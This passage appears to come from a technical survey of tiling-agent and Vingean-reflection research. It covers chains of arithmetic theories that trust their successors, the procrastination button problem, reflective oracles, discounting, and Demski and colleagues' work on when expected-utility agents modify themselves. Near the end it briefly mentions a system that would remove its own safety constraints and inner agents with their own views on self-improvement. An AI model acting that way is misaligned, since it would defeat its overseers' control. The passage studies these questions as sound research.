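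The proof that T_0 is 1-consistent has the same structure as the proofs for the 2013 chains. If U proved a false eventual statement, the first such proof would have some number n. The guard would fail from there on, so T_n would be plain PA and T_0 would amount to PA with n layers of trust, which U proves 1-consistent. U therefore proves that if U is not 1-consistent, then T_0 is, or equivalently, that if T_0 is not 1-consistent, then U is. If T_0 were not 1-consistent, that would be a true Σ2 statement, and U could use it to prove its own 1-consistency. The higher version of Gödel's theorem rules this out, even when U may use true Σ2 statements.

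The later theories are then 1-consistent in turn. T_0 proves that T_1 is 1-consistent, which is a Π2 statement, and T_0's Π2 theorems are true. The same argument carries on from T_1. Łełyk and Walsh claim only 1-consistency, but full soundness follows, as it did for Christiano and Fallenstein, because each theory adds a single true axiom to PA. So this is a true chain whose theories contain PA and whose trust covers eventual and Π2 statements.

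The Löb argument that produced Herreshoff's false theorem does not work here. It relied on the chain's trust covering F, the statement that some guard fails. A finite calculation could check each guard there, so F was an eventual statement. The new guard succeeds at the end of an open-ended search, so its failure means that some promised event never happens. This makes F a Σ2 statement, which the chain's trust does not cover.

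An agent A that reasons in T_0 can now hand an undated letter to a successor B that reasons in T_1, which an agent using Christiano and Fallenstein's T_0 could not do. If B acts only on proofs in T_1 that its act gets the letter delivered, and otherwise uses the ordinary post, A can infer that the letter will be delivered. The agents can also prove more mathematics, including that hydras of all heights die, because T_n trusts PA about Π2 statements.

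Like the earlier chains, this one is artificial. Walsh (2021) points out in *On the hierarchy of natural theories* that nobody can yet define "natural" precisely, so nobody can prove that natural theories never form an endless descending chain.

### Why the construction stops at Σ2

Pakhomov and Walsh prove that no program can list such a chain at the next level. Their proof uses Gödel's second theorem directly, without the self-referring statement φ(i) of the procrastination theorem. Let D be the statement that some program lists an endless chain of theories containing EA, in which the first theory is 2-consistent and each theory proves that the next is 2-consistent. The proof takes place in EA with D as an extra axiom.

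1. Take such a chain and leave out T_0. It is still true of the rest that each theory proves the next one 2-consistent. This is a Π2 statement, because it asserts that for every theory there is a proof.
2. T_0 is 2-consistent, so one can add this true Π2 statement to T_0 without contradiction.
3. T_0 also proves that T_1 is 2-consistent. With the added statement, it therefore proves that the shortened chain is of the kind D describes, and so it proves D.
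4. A consistent theory that contains EA thus proves D, so EA together with D is consistent.

EA with D has now proved its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem it is inconsistent, so D is false.

The same argument fails at its second line on the middle level. A 1-consistent theory stays consistent when every true never-statement is added to it, but "each theory proves the next one 1-consistent" is still Π2, because the proofs can be arbitrarily long. This failure leaves room for the chain over PA. But if PA proves that the whole chain works, then T_0 proves it too, and Friedman, Smoryński and Solovay's negative result follows by the same argument.

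### Definitions that no program can supply

The logicians Antonio Montalbán and Shavrukov independently asked whether the impossibility at Σ2 still holds if the chain need not be computable. Such a chain might be computed with a halting oracle, an imaginary device that determines whether any given program ever stops, or with a stronger oracle that does the same for programs that use the first. In December 2025 Łełyk and Walsh showed that the answer depends on how a formula describes the chain.

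A formula can define a chain by stating which sentences are axioms of each T_n. There is a chain of 2-consistent theories with a Π1 definition of this kind, so a halting oracle is enough to decide whether a given sentence is an axiom of a given T_n. A Σ1 definition is impossible because it would give a program that lists the chain, and no such program exists.

Alternatively, the formula can name, for each theory T_n, a program that lists its axioms. Each theory must then prove that whichever program the formula names next is 2-consistent. A Π2 formula can do this but a Σ2 formula cannot, so the stronger oracle suffices but one halting oracle does not. Łełyk and Walsh also considered a looser requirement, that T_n prove the next program 2-consistent directly, without going through the formula. A Σ2 formula still fails if each theory proves that there is a next program.

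The general method applies the guard described above one level up. Trust about never-statements needs a guard that a calculation can settle, and trust about eventual statements needs one that a search will eventually confirm. For trust about Σ2 statements, the guard requires that every Σ2 statement that U proves with a proof up to n is true, with U strengthened to match. No search can confirm that this condition holds.

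Such chains are no use to a builder. All the guards are in fact true, so T_n is simply PA with the axiom "the next theory, as the formula defines it, is 2-consistent", which any computer could print. But T_n may not prove that the next theory's printed axioms are the ones the formula defines, because that requires the next guard. If A builds B to run on the printed axioms, A's trust may therefore not apply to B. A's trust must fail to apply at infinitely many links, because otherwise the printed theories would form a listable chain of the kind that Pakhomov and Walsh excluded.

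Π1₁ statements, at a still higher level, begin with "for every set of numbers" and can express claims such as that a hydra dies whatever strategy an immortal player follows. Pakhomov and Walsh showed that there is no endless chain, even a non-computable one, in which every theory is sound for Π1₁ statements and proves that the next is too. This result applies to theories that contain ACA₀, a theory about sets of numbers that proves the same arithmetic as PA. The proof runs as before, except that "there is such a chain" is now a statement that, if true, can be added to a theory with this soundness without causing a contradiction.

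### Button agents that stop searching

Yudkowsky's button shows what is lost at the middle level. The following argument is new and unrefereed, but it uses only the theorems above and the reasoning behind the procrastination theorem.

In any true chain at the middle level, a program lists the chain, every T_n contains PA, and every T_n proves T_{n+1} 1-consistent. Given such a chain, agent n acts at step n. It searches the proofs in T_n with at most g(n) symbols for a proof of the statement E(n), "some agent after agent n presses the button". If it finds one, it does not press the button. Otherwise it presses.

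The limit g can be any rule for which PA proves that the calculation always ends, such as n², 2ⁿ or a tower of n twos. A proof must also be checkable by a short calculation. If a proof uses an axiom that the program prints only after a long search, it must include the record of that search, which counts towards the proof's length.

In Yudkowsky's version the agents search without limit, and "some later agent presses" is a Σ2 statement. The limit makes it simpler. A finite calculation now settles whether a given agent presses, so E(n) is an eventual statement, and the chain's trust covers it. T_n can reason like this:

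1. Suppose that no agent after agent n presses. Then agent n+1 does not press.
2. So agent n+1 has found a proof of E(n+1) in T_{n+1}.
3. T_{n+1} is right about eventual statements, so E(n+1) is true, and some agent after agent n+1 presses.
4. That agent also comes after agent n, which contradicts the supposition.

Hence T_n proves E(n). In the procrastination theorem, the corresponding proof caused the failure because every agent could rely on it. Here T_n is sound, so E(n) is true for every n. After each agent, then, some later agent presses the button, so infinitely many agents press it.

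An agent that presses has found no proof of E(n) within its limit, although its theory T_n does prove E(n). So at infinitely many steps, the shortest proof of E(n) in T_n has more than g(n) symbols.

But the four lines are the same for every agent, apart from the numeral for n. The only part that can grow faster than that is the proof, used in the third line, that T_{n+1} is 1-consistent. So the proofs of trust must themselves be long at infinitely many links. The designer was free to choose g, so the result holds for every limit that PA can handle: *in a true chain at this level, the shortest proofs of trust exceed each such limit infinitely often.*

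Pakhomov and Walsh's method leads to the same conclusion without agents. Suppose that every T_n had a proof of trust at most g(n) symbols long. "Each theory proves the next one 1-consistent within the limit" would then be a true never-statement, since a finite check settles it for each theory. A 1-consistent T_0 stays 1-consistent when a true never-statement is added, so the second line of their argument would work, and such a chain could not exist.

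This is why the easily computed guard of 2013 cannot be used here. Herreshoff's guard tests whether a single number encodes a contradiction in ZF, and PA can bound the length of that calculation for every n at once. The proofs of trust would then be short, which would force the chain to contain theories that are wrong about some eventual statement, as Herreshoff's does. Christiano and Fallenstein can use the easily computed guard because their trust extends only to consistency, which does not support the third line.

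Łełyk and Walsh's guard takes so long to confirm that PA cannot bound the time, as the result requires. U proves that hydras of all heights die, so it has a fairly short proof that any particular hydra dies under a given way of cutting. The guard is confirmed only after the search has followed every hydra covered by the first n proofs until it dies.

A designer convinced that the guards hold could write the trust axiom straight into each theory to avoid the wait, but this would only move the long proof by one generation. A's theory would be PA plus the axiom that the theory the program lists next is 1-consistent. B's theory would have its own axiom written in too, and A would need the record of B's search to show that the program lists that axiom.

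### Whether late trust is good enough

The chain over PA is endless and true, but its trust extends only to Π2 statements. Full trust covers every statement of arithmetic, so the chain is not a counterexample to the general claim. It does refute a stronger claim that the earlier constructions might suggest, that agents in a true chain cannot hand on undated tasks. Agents in this chain can hand on the task of delivering the letter, and the letter does arrive.

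The drawback is delay, because agent n cannot vouch for its successor until its search has ended. Until then it has only PA, which isn't enough to vouch for any successor. Every wait in this chain is finite, so in principle no wait harms a goal that has no deadline. But waiting can prevent a letter from being delivered, because roads close and machines wear out. The agent might wait longer than any machine lasts, and PA gives no estimate of when the search will finish.

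The delay starts late, however. Under an ordinary coding, a number with fewer than a hundred digits does not encode a proof of anything that takes long to confirm. The first agents, more of them than anyone could ever build, therefore have almost nothing to check, and their proofs of trust are short. But if the limit g leaves room for the four-line argument from the start, all those agents find their proof and leave the button alone. An agent does press it at an ordinary step, as the theorem guarantees, but long after anyone could benefit.

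If the limit is too tight for even the four lines, agent 0 presses at once. A designer can also have guard n cover many more proofs than the first n, which brings the demanding checks forward to the first few agents. One of them then presses early, because they can't establish the trust that would have excused them from pressing. Making trust easier to establish delays the press, so the designer can only choose where in the chain the agents change from trusting to pressing.

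The endless chain also offers little that a finite line lacks, as long as trust is easy to obtain. A designer who wants at most N generations, where N has a hundred digits, can start from PA+N, and that line also handles Σ2 goals. With the endless chain, nobody has to choose N, and the line never reaches an agent that can't vouch for any successor.

Σ2 goals need some such limit. Suppose the goal is to end smallpox permanently on some day. If A names the day, "nobody catches smallpox after day s" is a never-goal, and even Christiano and Fallenstein's agents can pass it from one generation to the next forever. A can also leave the choice to B, by building B so that it acts only once it has named a day and proved that its act ends the disease by then. A then needs to trust B's theory only about never-statements to conclude that the disease ends on some day. But B cannot pass the choice to a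 successor C in the same way, because B would have to name a day before C had chosen one. A designer can allow ten postponements, or a thousand, with a slightly different rule for each generation, but the number has to be settled at some point, and after the last postponement an agent must name the day itself.

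## Successors that maximise expected utility (2015–2026)

The agents in the true chains act only when they have a proof. Most theories of rational choice require only that an agent estimate the expected utility of each act and choose the act with the highest estimate. Building a successor is evaluated like any other act, so the builder must estimate what the successor will do. This is hard if the successor is cleverer than the builder or is also trying to predict the builder.

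### Agents that ask an oracle about one another

Suppose two agents play Matching Pennies. Each picks heads or tails, and one wins if the picks match while the other wins if they differ. Each can read the other's program. If each predicts the other by running its program, neither ever finishes, because each simulation must simulate the other agent in turn. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, solve this with a reflective oracle, which answers questions about whether a program's probability of giving a certain output is above a stated value. The oracle may answer at random only when the probability exactly equals that value, and it may then use any odds. Agents consulted such an oracle in one version of the button problem.

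For example, a program might ask the oracle whether its own chance of outputting 1 is above 50%, then do the opposite of what the answer predicts. If the oracle answered yes more than half the time, the program would output 1 less than half the time, and the oracle should always have answered no. If it answered yes less than half the time, it should always have answered yes. So the oracle must answer yes exactly half the time. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that some oracle meets the conditions for all programs at once, provided the programs halt with probability 1.

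With such an oracle, an agent that chooses between two acts needs to ask only one question. Suppose that it can press a button or wait, and that utilities lie between 0 and 1. It describes to the oracle a program that outputs 1 with this probability:

> ½ + ½ × (expected utility of pressing − expected utility of waiting)

The agent presses if the oracle answers that the probability is above ½, and otherwise waits. If the two utilities are equal, the probability is exactly ½ and the oracle may give either answer. The utilities may depend on other agents that use the same oracle. Fallenstein and colleagues show that the agents then play a Nash equilibrium, in which no player would gain by changing only its own strategy. In Matching Pennies, for example, each agent picks heads half the time.

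An agent can use this oracle to estimate a successor's acts. Abram Demski, formerly of MIRI, describes this in *Seeking Collaborators* as a sort of "prophecy" that lets a computation look ahead to the output of any other, including itself. The oracle therefore does not help with the Vingean principle, which requires a builder to trust a successor whose acts it cannot foresee.

Some reflective oracles are limit-computable. This means a program can keep revising its guess at an answer, and the guess will eventually stop changing, but the program can't tell when it has. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) takes this as a sign that such oracles might have a real-world counterpart. It also acknowledges that the assumption that all the agents share the same oracle is hard to justify.

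### The button with and without a discount

In the oracle version of Yudkowsky's button problem, every agent can be certain that a later agent will press the button, although none ever does. This false certainty comes from how the agents estimate the future. A program that simulated the later agents one by one would run for ever if none of them pressed, and the oracle's conditions do not cover such programs. *Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* therefore uses a program that asks the oracle instead of simulating. After each answer, the program tosses a coin to decide whether to stop or to halve the range of possible probabilities. On average it stops after two questions.

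Each program halts, but it only links one agent's estimate to the next. Let X(n) be the estimated utility at step n, which is 1 if agent n presses and equals X(n+1) if it waits. As in Fallenstein and Soares's model, the estimates can all be 1 even if every agent waits. In that case pressing and waiting have the same estimated utility, the probability in the agent's question is exactly ½, and the oracle's answers may lead every agent to wait.

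Now suppose that each step of delay multiplies the value of a press by 0.9. Measured at step n, a press at step n is worth 1 and a press at the next step is worth 0.9. If agent n waits, X(n) is now 0.9 × X(n+1). No estimate can exceed 1, so waiting is worth at most 0.9. The probability in the agent's question is therefore at least ½ + ½ × (1 − 0.9) = 0.55, so the oracle must answer yes, and agent 0 presses.

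The discount also removes the false estimate. If every agent waited, X(0) would be 0.9 times X(1), 0.81 times X(2), and so on. It would be below 1% of X(44) and an even smaller share of each later estimate. X(0) can therefore only be 0, which is the correct value if nobody presses the button.

Agents with this discount still wait when waiting is worthwhile. Suppose a press becomes 20% more valuable with each step for five steps, then stops improving. Each of the first five waits multiplies the discounted value by 1.2 × 0.9 = 1.08, so agents 0 to 4 wait and agent 5 presses. But if the value grew by 20% a step for ever, a discount of 0.9 would be too weak, because pressing one step later would always be worth more, so no step would be best.

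Fallenstein's suggestion, that sufficiently late acts should make only a small difference to the total, covers both cases because it does not prescribe a rate. Such a utility function is continuous and resembles a goal with a deadline. With a fixed prize and a discount of 0.9, for example, everything the agents do after step 44 changes the total by less than 1%. Without a discount, a press at step 1,000,000 still raises the total from 0 to 1.

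### What a discount costs

Goals of the form "this never happens" are not continuous either. If a dam that never bursts is worth 1 and any other dam is worth 0, a burst at step 1,000,000 still reduces the value to 0. Christiano and Fallenstein's true chain can protect such a dam without discounting, but agents with a reflective oracle might not. The same method sets the estimated value at step n to 0 if the dam bursts at that step, and otherwise to the estimate at step n+1. This allows every estimate to be 0 even if the dam never bursts. Each agent is then certain that the dam will eventually burst and values all its actions at 0, so it may open the sluice.

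A discount also prevents this error, but it makes the agent give little weight to the distant future. Suppose that a dam standing at step 0 adds 0.1 to the agent's utility, and that each later step adds 0.9 times as much as the one before, so that a dam that stands for ever is worth 1. All the steps from step 50 onwards then add up to about 0.005, so the agent would accept a certain burst at step 50 in return for a present benefit of 0.01. With a discount of 0.999 it would accept the same trade for a burst at about step 5,300, and a discount still closer to 1 would only move the date later.

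The commenter who asked about the wonderful civilisation that eventually dies raised the same objection, but thought that designers might still want continuous utility functions.

A discount is justified when it describes a fact. If the button's machinery has a 10% chance of breaking down at each step, a press planned for the next step has only a 90% chance of happening. The calculation is the same as with a discount of 0.9, although the agent cares about late presses as much as early ones. The discount here is a belief about the machinery. If the machinery is in fact reliable, a designer who adds a discount to get the behaviour they want gives the agents either a false belief or a different goal.

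### When an agent would leave itself alone

In *Understanding Trust* (2025), Demski, Hsia and Rapoport look, without using an oracle, for conditions under which expected-utility agents keep their own design. They start from Stuart Armstrong's 2013 observation that Löb's theorem fails for probabilistic belief. Armstrong's example uses a contradiction, F. A system that knows that the probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to 1 can prove that F's probability is not above 90%. It therefore proves "if F's probability is above 90%, then F", because the first half is false. If Löb's theorem held for such beliefs, the system would also have to prove F. PA cannot begin the same argument, because it cannot prove that it does not prove F.

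Demski notes in *Probabilistic Payor Lemma?* that some arguments showing that agents that act on proofs cooperate with one another rely on Löb's theorem, so they do not carry over directly to probabilities, where the theorem fails.

Armstrong had removed an obstacle without showing that any agent trusts its successors. To show this, Demski and colleagues define trust as a preference. One agent trusts another if it does not prefer to modify the other when given the chance. The definition also covers the same agent at two different times.

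Ordinary expected-utility agents can fail this test for reasons that have nothing to do with logic. Suppose a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $10. On tails, it pays the agent $100 if the agent would have handed over the $10 on heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth $45 on average and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. But once the agent has seen heads, paying only loses it $10, so it refuses. An agent that foresees this would rewrite itself beforehand so that it pays.

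Demski and colleagues therefore study updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. An updateless agent responds to each situation as it would have wanted to commit itself to respond before it learned anything. In one version of the theory, the agent chooses its whole policy at once, which amounts to a table with an act for every situation it might face. For this version they can prove that the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself:

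1. Take any policy that includes acts of self-modification. Each of these acts overwrites some entries in the table.
2. Write a new table with those entries already changed. Replace each act of self-modification with an imitation that looks the same from outside, such as a robot pretending to solder its own circuits.
3. The new policy behaves outwardly just like the old one, and it contains no self-modification.
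4. Assume that utility depends only on outward behaviour. Both policies then have the same expected utility.
5. So for every policy that modifies the agent, there is an equally good one that does not.

The proof depends on the assumption in its fourth line, which Demski and colleagues call fairness. Some such assumption is unavoidable, since a world that rewarded agents for rewriting themselves would give any agent a reason to do it. Demski and colleagues still find the result unsatisfying, because the agent makes every decision in a single calculation. This means no earlier decision has to trust a later one, and a powerful agent could not realistically work out its whole future in advance.

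### Faith in a choice not yet made

In the other version of the theory, the agent chooses an act for each situation separately and may be unsure what it will choose in the others. This can lead to poor choices. Suppose that somebody asks an agent to press a red or a green button, erases its memory of the choice, and then asks again, saying that this is the second time. The agent gets $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it thinks there is more than a two-thirds chance that its other choice is red, pressing red has the higher expected payoff, although pressing green twice would pay more. An agent that expects to face such a problem has a reason to modify itself, so any theorem about this version has to exclude these cases.

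One of their theorems does so simply by assuming that such traps do not occur, which Demski and colleagues regard as a bold assumption that explains little. Their main theorem has the agent reason about its own rule instead. It covers only modifications that force one later choice and do not cause further modifications. Suppose that the agent could force its later self to take an act c:

1. By a version of the fairness assumption, forcing c is worth the same as not forcing anything and having the later self choose c anyway.
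2. This is worth no more than the best pair of acts, one for now and one for later.
3. The best pair is worth no more than the best act now, combined with whatever a calculation of the best pair will pick for later.
4. The later self, which considers only its own situation, will pick the same act as that calculation.
5. The agent is certain that its later self follows this rule. So leaving the later choice alone is worth at least as much as forcing c.

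The third line is an assumption that Demski and colleagues call "Faith in Joint Argmax", where the argmax is the option with the highest value. An agent that is unsure of its own calculations can violate it. Suppose the agent now values a later act a at 0.8 and another, b, at 0.3, but thinks there is a 10% chance that an error in the later calculation will make it choose b. Leaving the choice alone is worth 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.75, whereas forcing a is worth 0.8, so the agent would modify itself.

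To rule this out, the agent must value a choice it has not yet made as highly as if it already knew what it would choose. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you find it, and they concede that this requirement almost violates the Vingean principle. So the agent derives its trust from knowledge of its own rule, but the step that would be doubtful if the successor were cleverer is an assumption.

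The theorem also does not cover an endless series of changes. Demski and colleagues think it should extend to many more kinds of modification, but they expect some limit to remain for agents that learn. A modification that permanently changes infinitely many later choices has consequences that never end, so the agent cannot learn from experience how good it was. In *understanding trust project update* (January 2026), Demski describes a later paper, *Communication & Trust*, as an incremental improvement. It no longer treats self-modification as a separate class of acts that always work as planned, and instead gives every act some chance of disrupting the agent's computation.

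### An error that must average out to zero

*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, a set of unsigned working notes from 2026, allows the assumption to fail by a small amount, ε, which would be 0.05 in the example above. The proof uses the assumption only once and no later step enlarges the error, so a modification can look at most ε better than leaving the later choice alone.

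An agent with a fixed error might still modify itself for a gain smaller than ε, so the error has to shrink. The notes consider an agent that faces the same kind of decision repeatedly, using a model of learning that Caspar Oesterheld, Demski and Vincent Conitzer published in 2023. The agent in that model tests hypotheses, each of which recommends an option and predicts its reward, and stops relying on those whose options yield less than predicted. If its estimates come to match the true values of the options, its average error over the rounds so far tends to zero. The agent can also misjudge which act its later self will pick, or whether that self will follow the rule, and the notes argue that under further conditions these errors also average out to zero.

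However, the errors need not stop. Suppose the error is 1 at rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, and 0 at all others. The agent has made 100 errors after 10,000 rounds, an average of 1%, and 1,000 after a million rounds, an average of 0.1%. The average tends to zero while the number of errors grows without limit. An agent that earns a little in each round can tolerate this, but an agent that guards a dam cannot, because one bad modification may burst it.

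At first, the notes also require that the agent's present act tell it nothing about its later choice. Otherwise it could take the worse act. Suppose act a is worth 0.9 if the later choice is good and 0.2 if it is bad, while act b is worth 0.8 or 0.1. Act a is better whatever the later choice is. But if the agent believes that a would go with the bad later choice and b with the good one, it values a at 0.2 and b at 0.8, and takes b.

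The notes give two ways to do without this condition. In one, the agent must estimate that its chosen act is the best whatever the later choice is. It can check this for itself, but it may settle on a policy that is not the best overall. In the other, the agent commits to trying every combination of acts infinitely often, but more and more rarely. It can do this without making any irreversible modification, by trying the act that the modification would have forced. But it must still try every act, and if one of them opens the sluice, the dam is lost. The notes acknowledge that an agent that gets only one round cannot explore at all.

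Both ways also assume that the modified agent keeps the same learning process and estimates. The notes leave open the case of a successor with its own learning process, which is the situation a builder faces when it makes a separate, cleverer machine.

### Whether the question is still the same

A tiling result of this kind does not guarantee that the agents achieve their goal. Suppose that each agent in an endless line wrongly believes that a later one is certain to press the button. Each agent then assigns waiting an expected utility of 1, the highest possible, so no modification can look better. Every agent trusts the next in Demski's sense, but none presses the button. Fairness and faith in later choices do not prevent this, because they concern how an agent compares acts by its own estimates, which are false here. To guarantee that an agent presses the button, a designer has to add something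 else, such as a continuous utility function.

These results are therefore not a counterexample to the general claim. They replace the question of whether a builder can establish that its successor will achieve the goal with the question of whether the builder would want the successor to be different. The new question also matters because, as Demski points out in *Seeking Collaborators*, people who build a system that would remove its own safety constraints if it could are in effect fighting it.

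Demski prefers the new question. In the discussion under that post, he writes that he has lost interest in the Löbian approach because he expects probabilistic results to be strong enough with "much less suspicious-looking solutions". He would also rather prove safety properties of a system as a whole than a safety statement about each act. But in MATS's *Abram Demski*, a page about his work for a research training programme, he writes that there are still "fundamental unknowns" about how one agent can trust another.

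A commenter in the same discussion suggests that designers could make the obstacle matter less by keeping the top level of a system, such as its learning algorithm, fixed and letting only what it learns become very powerful. No version would then have to justify a new top level. A similar restriction helps Fallenstein and Kumar's operating system, which needs to use trust only once if every update keeps the old proof checker.

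The fixed level has to stay in control, however. A respondent in the discussion objects that designers who do not know what algorithm their training has produced cannot rule out that it contains inner agents with their own views on self-improvement. The respondent adds that studying what the system would eventually converge to is not enough, because convergence takes too long. The commenter answers that sufficiently good guarantees about the whole system would also show that any such inner agents are too limited to improve themselves, but doubts that people will be able to obtain such guarantees within two decades.
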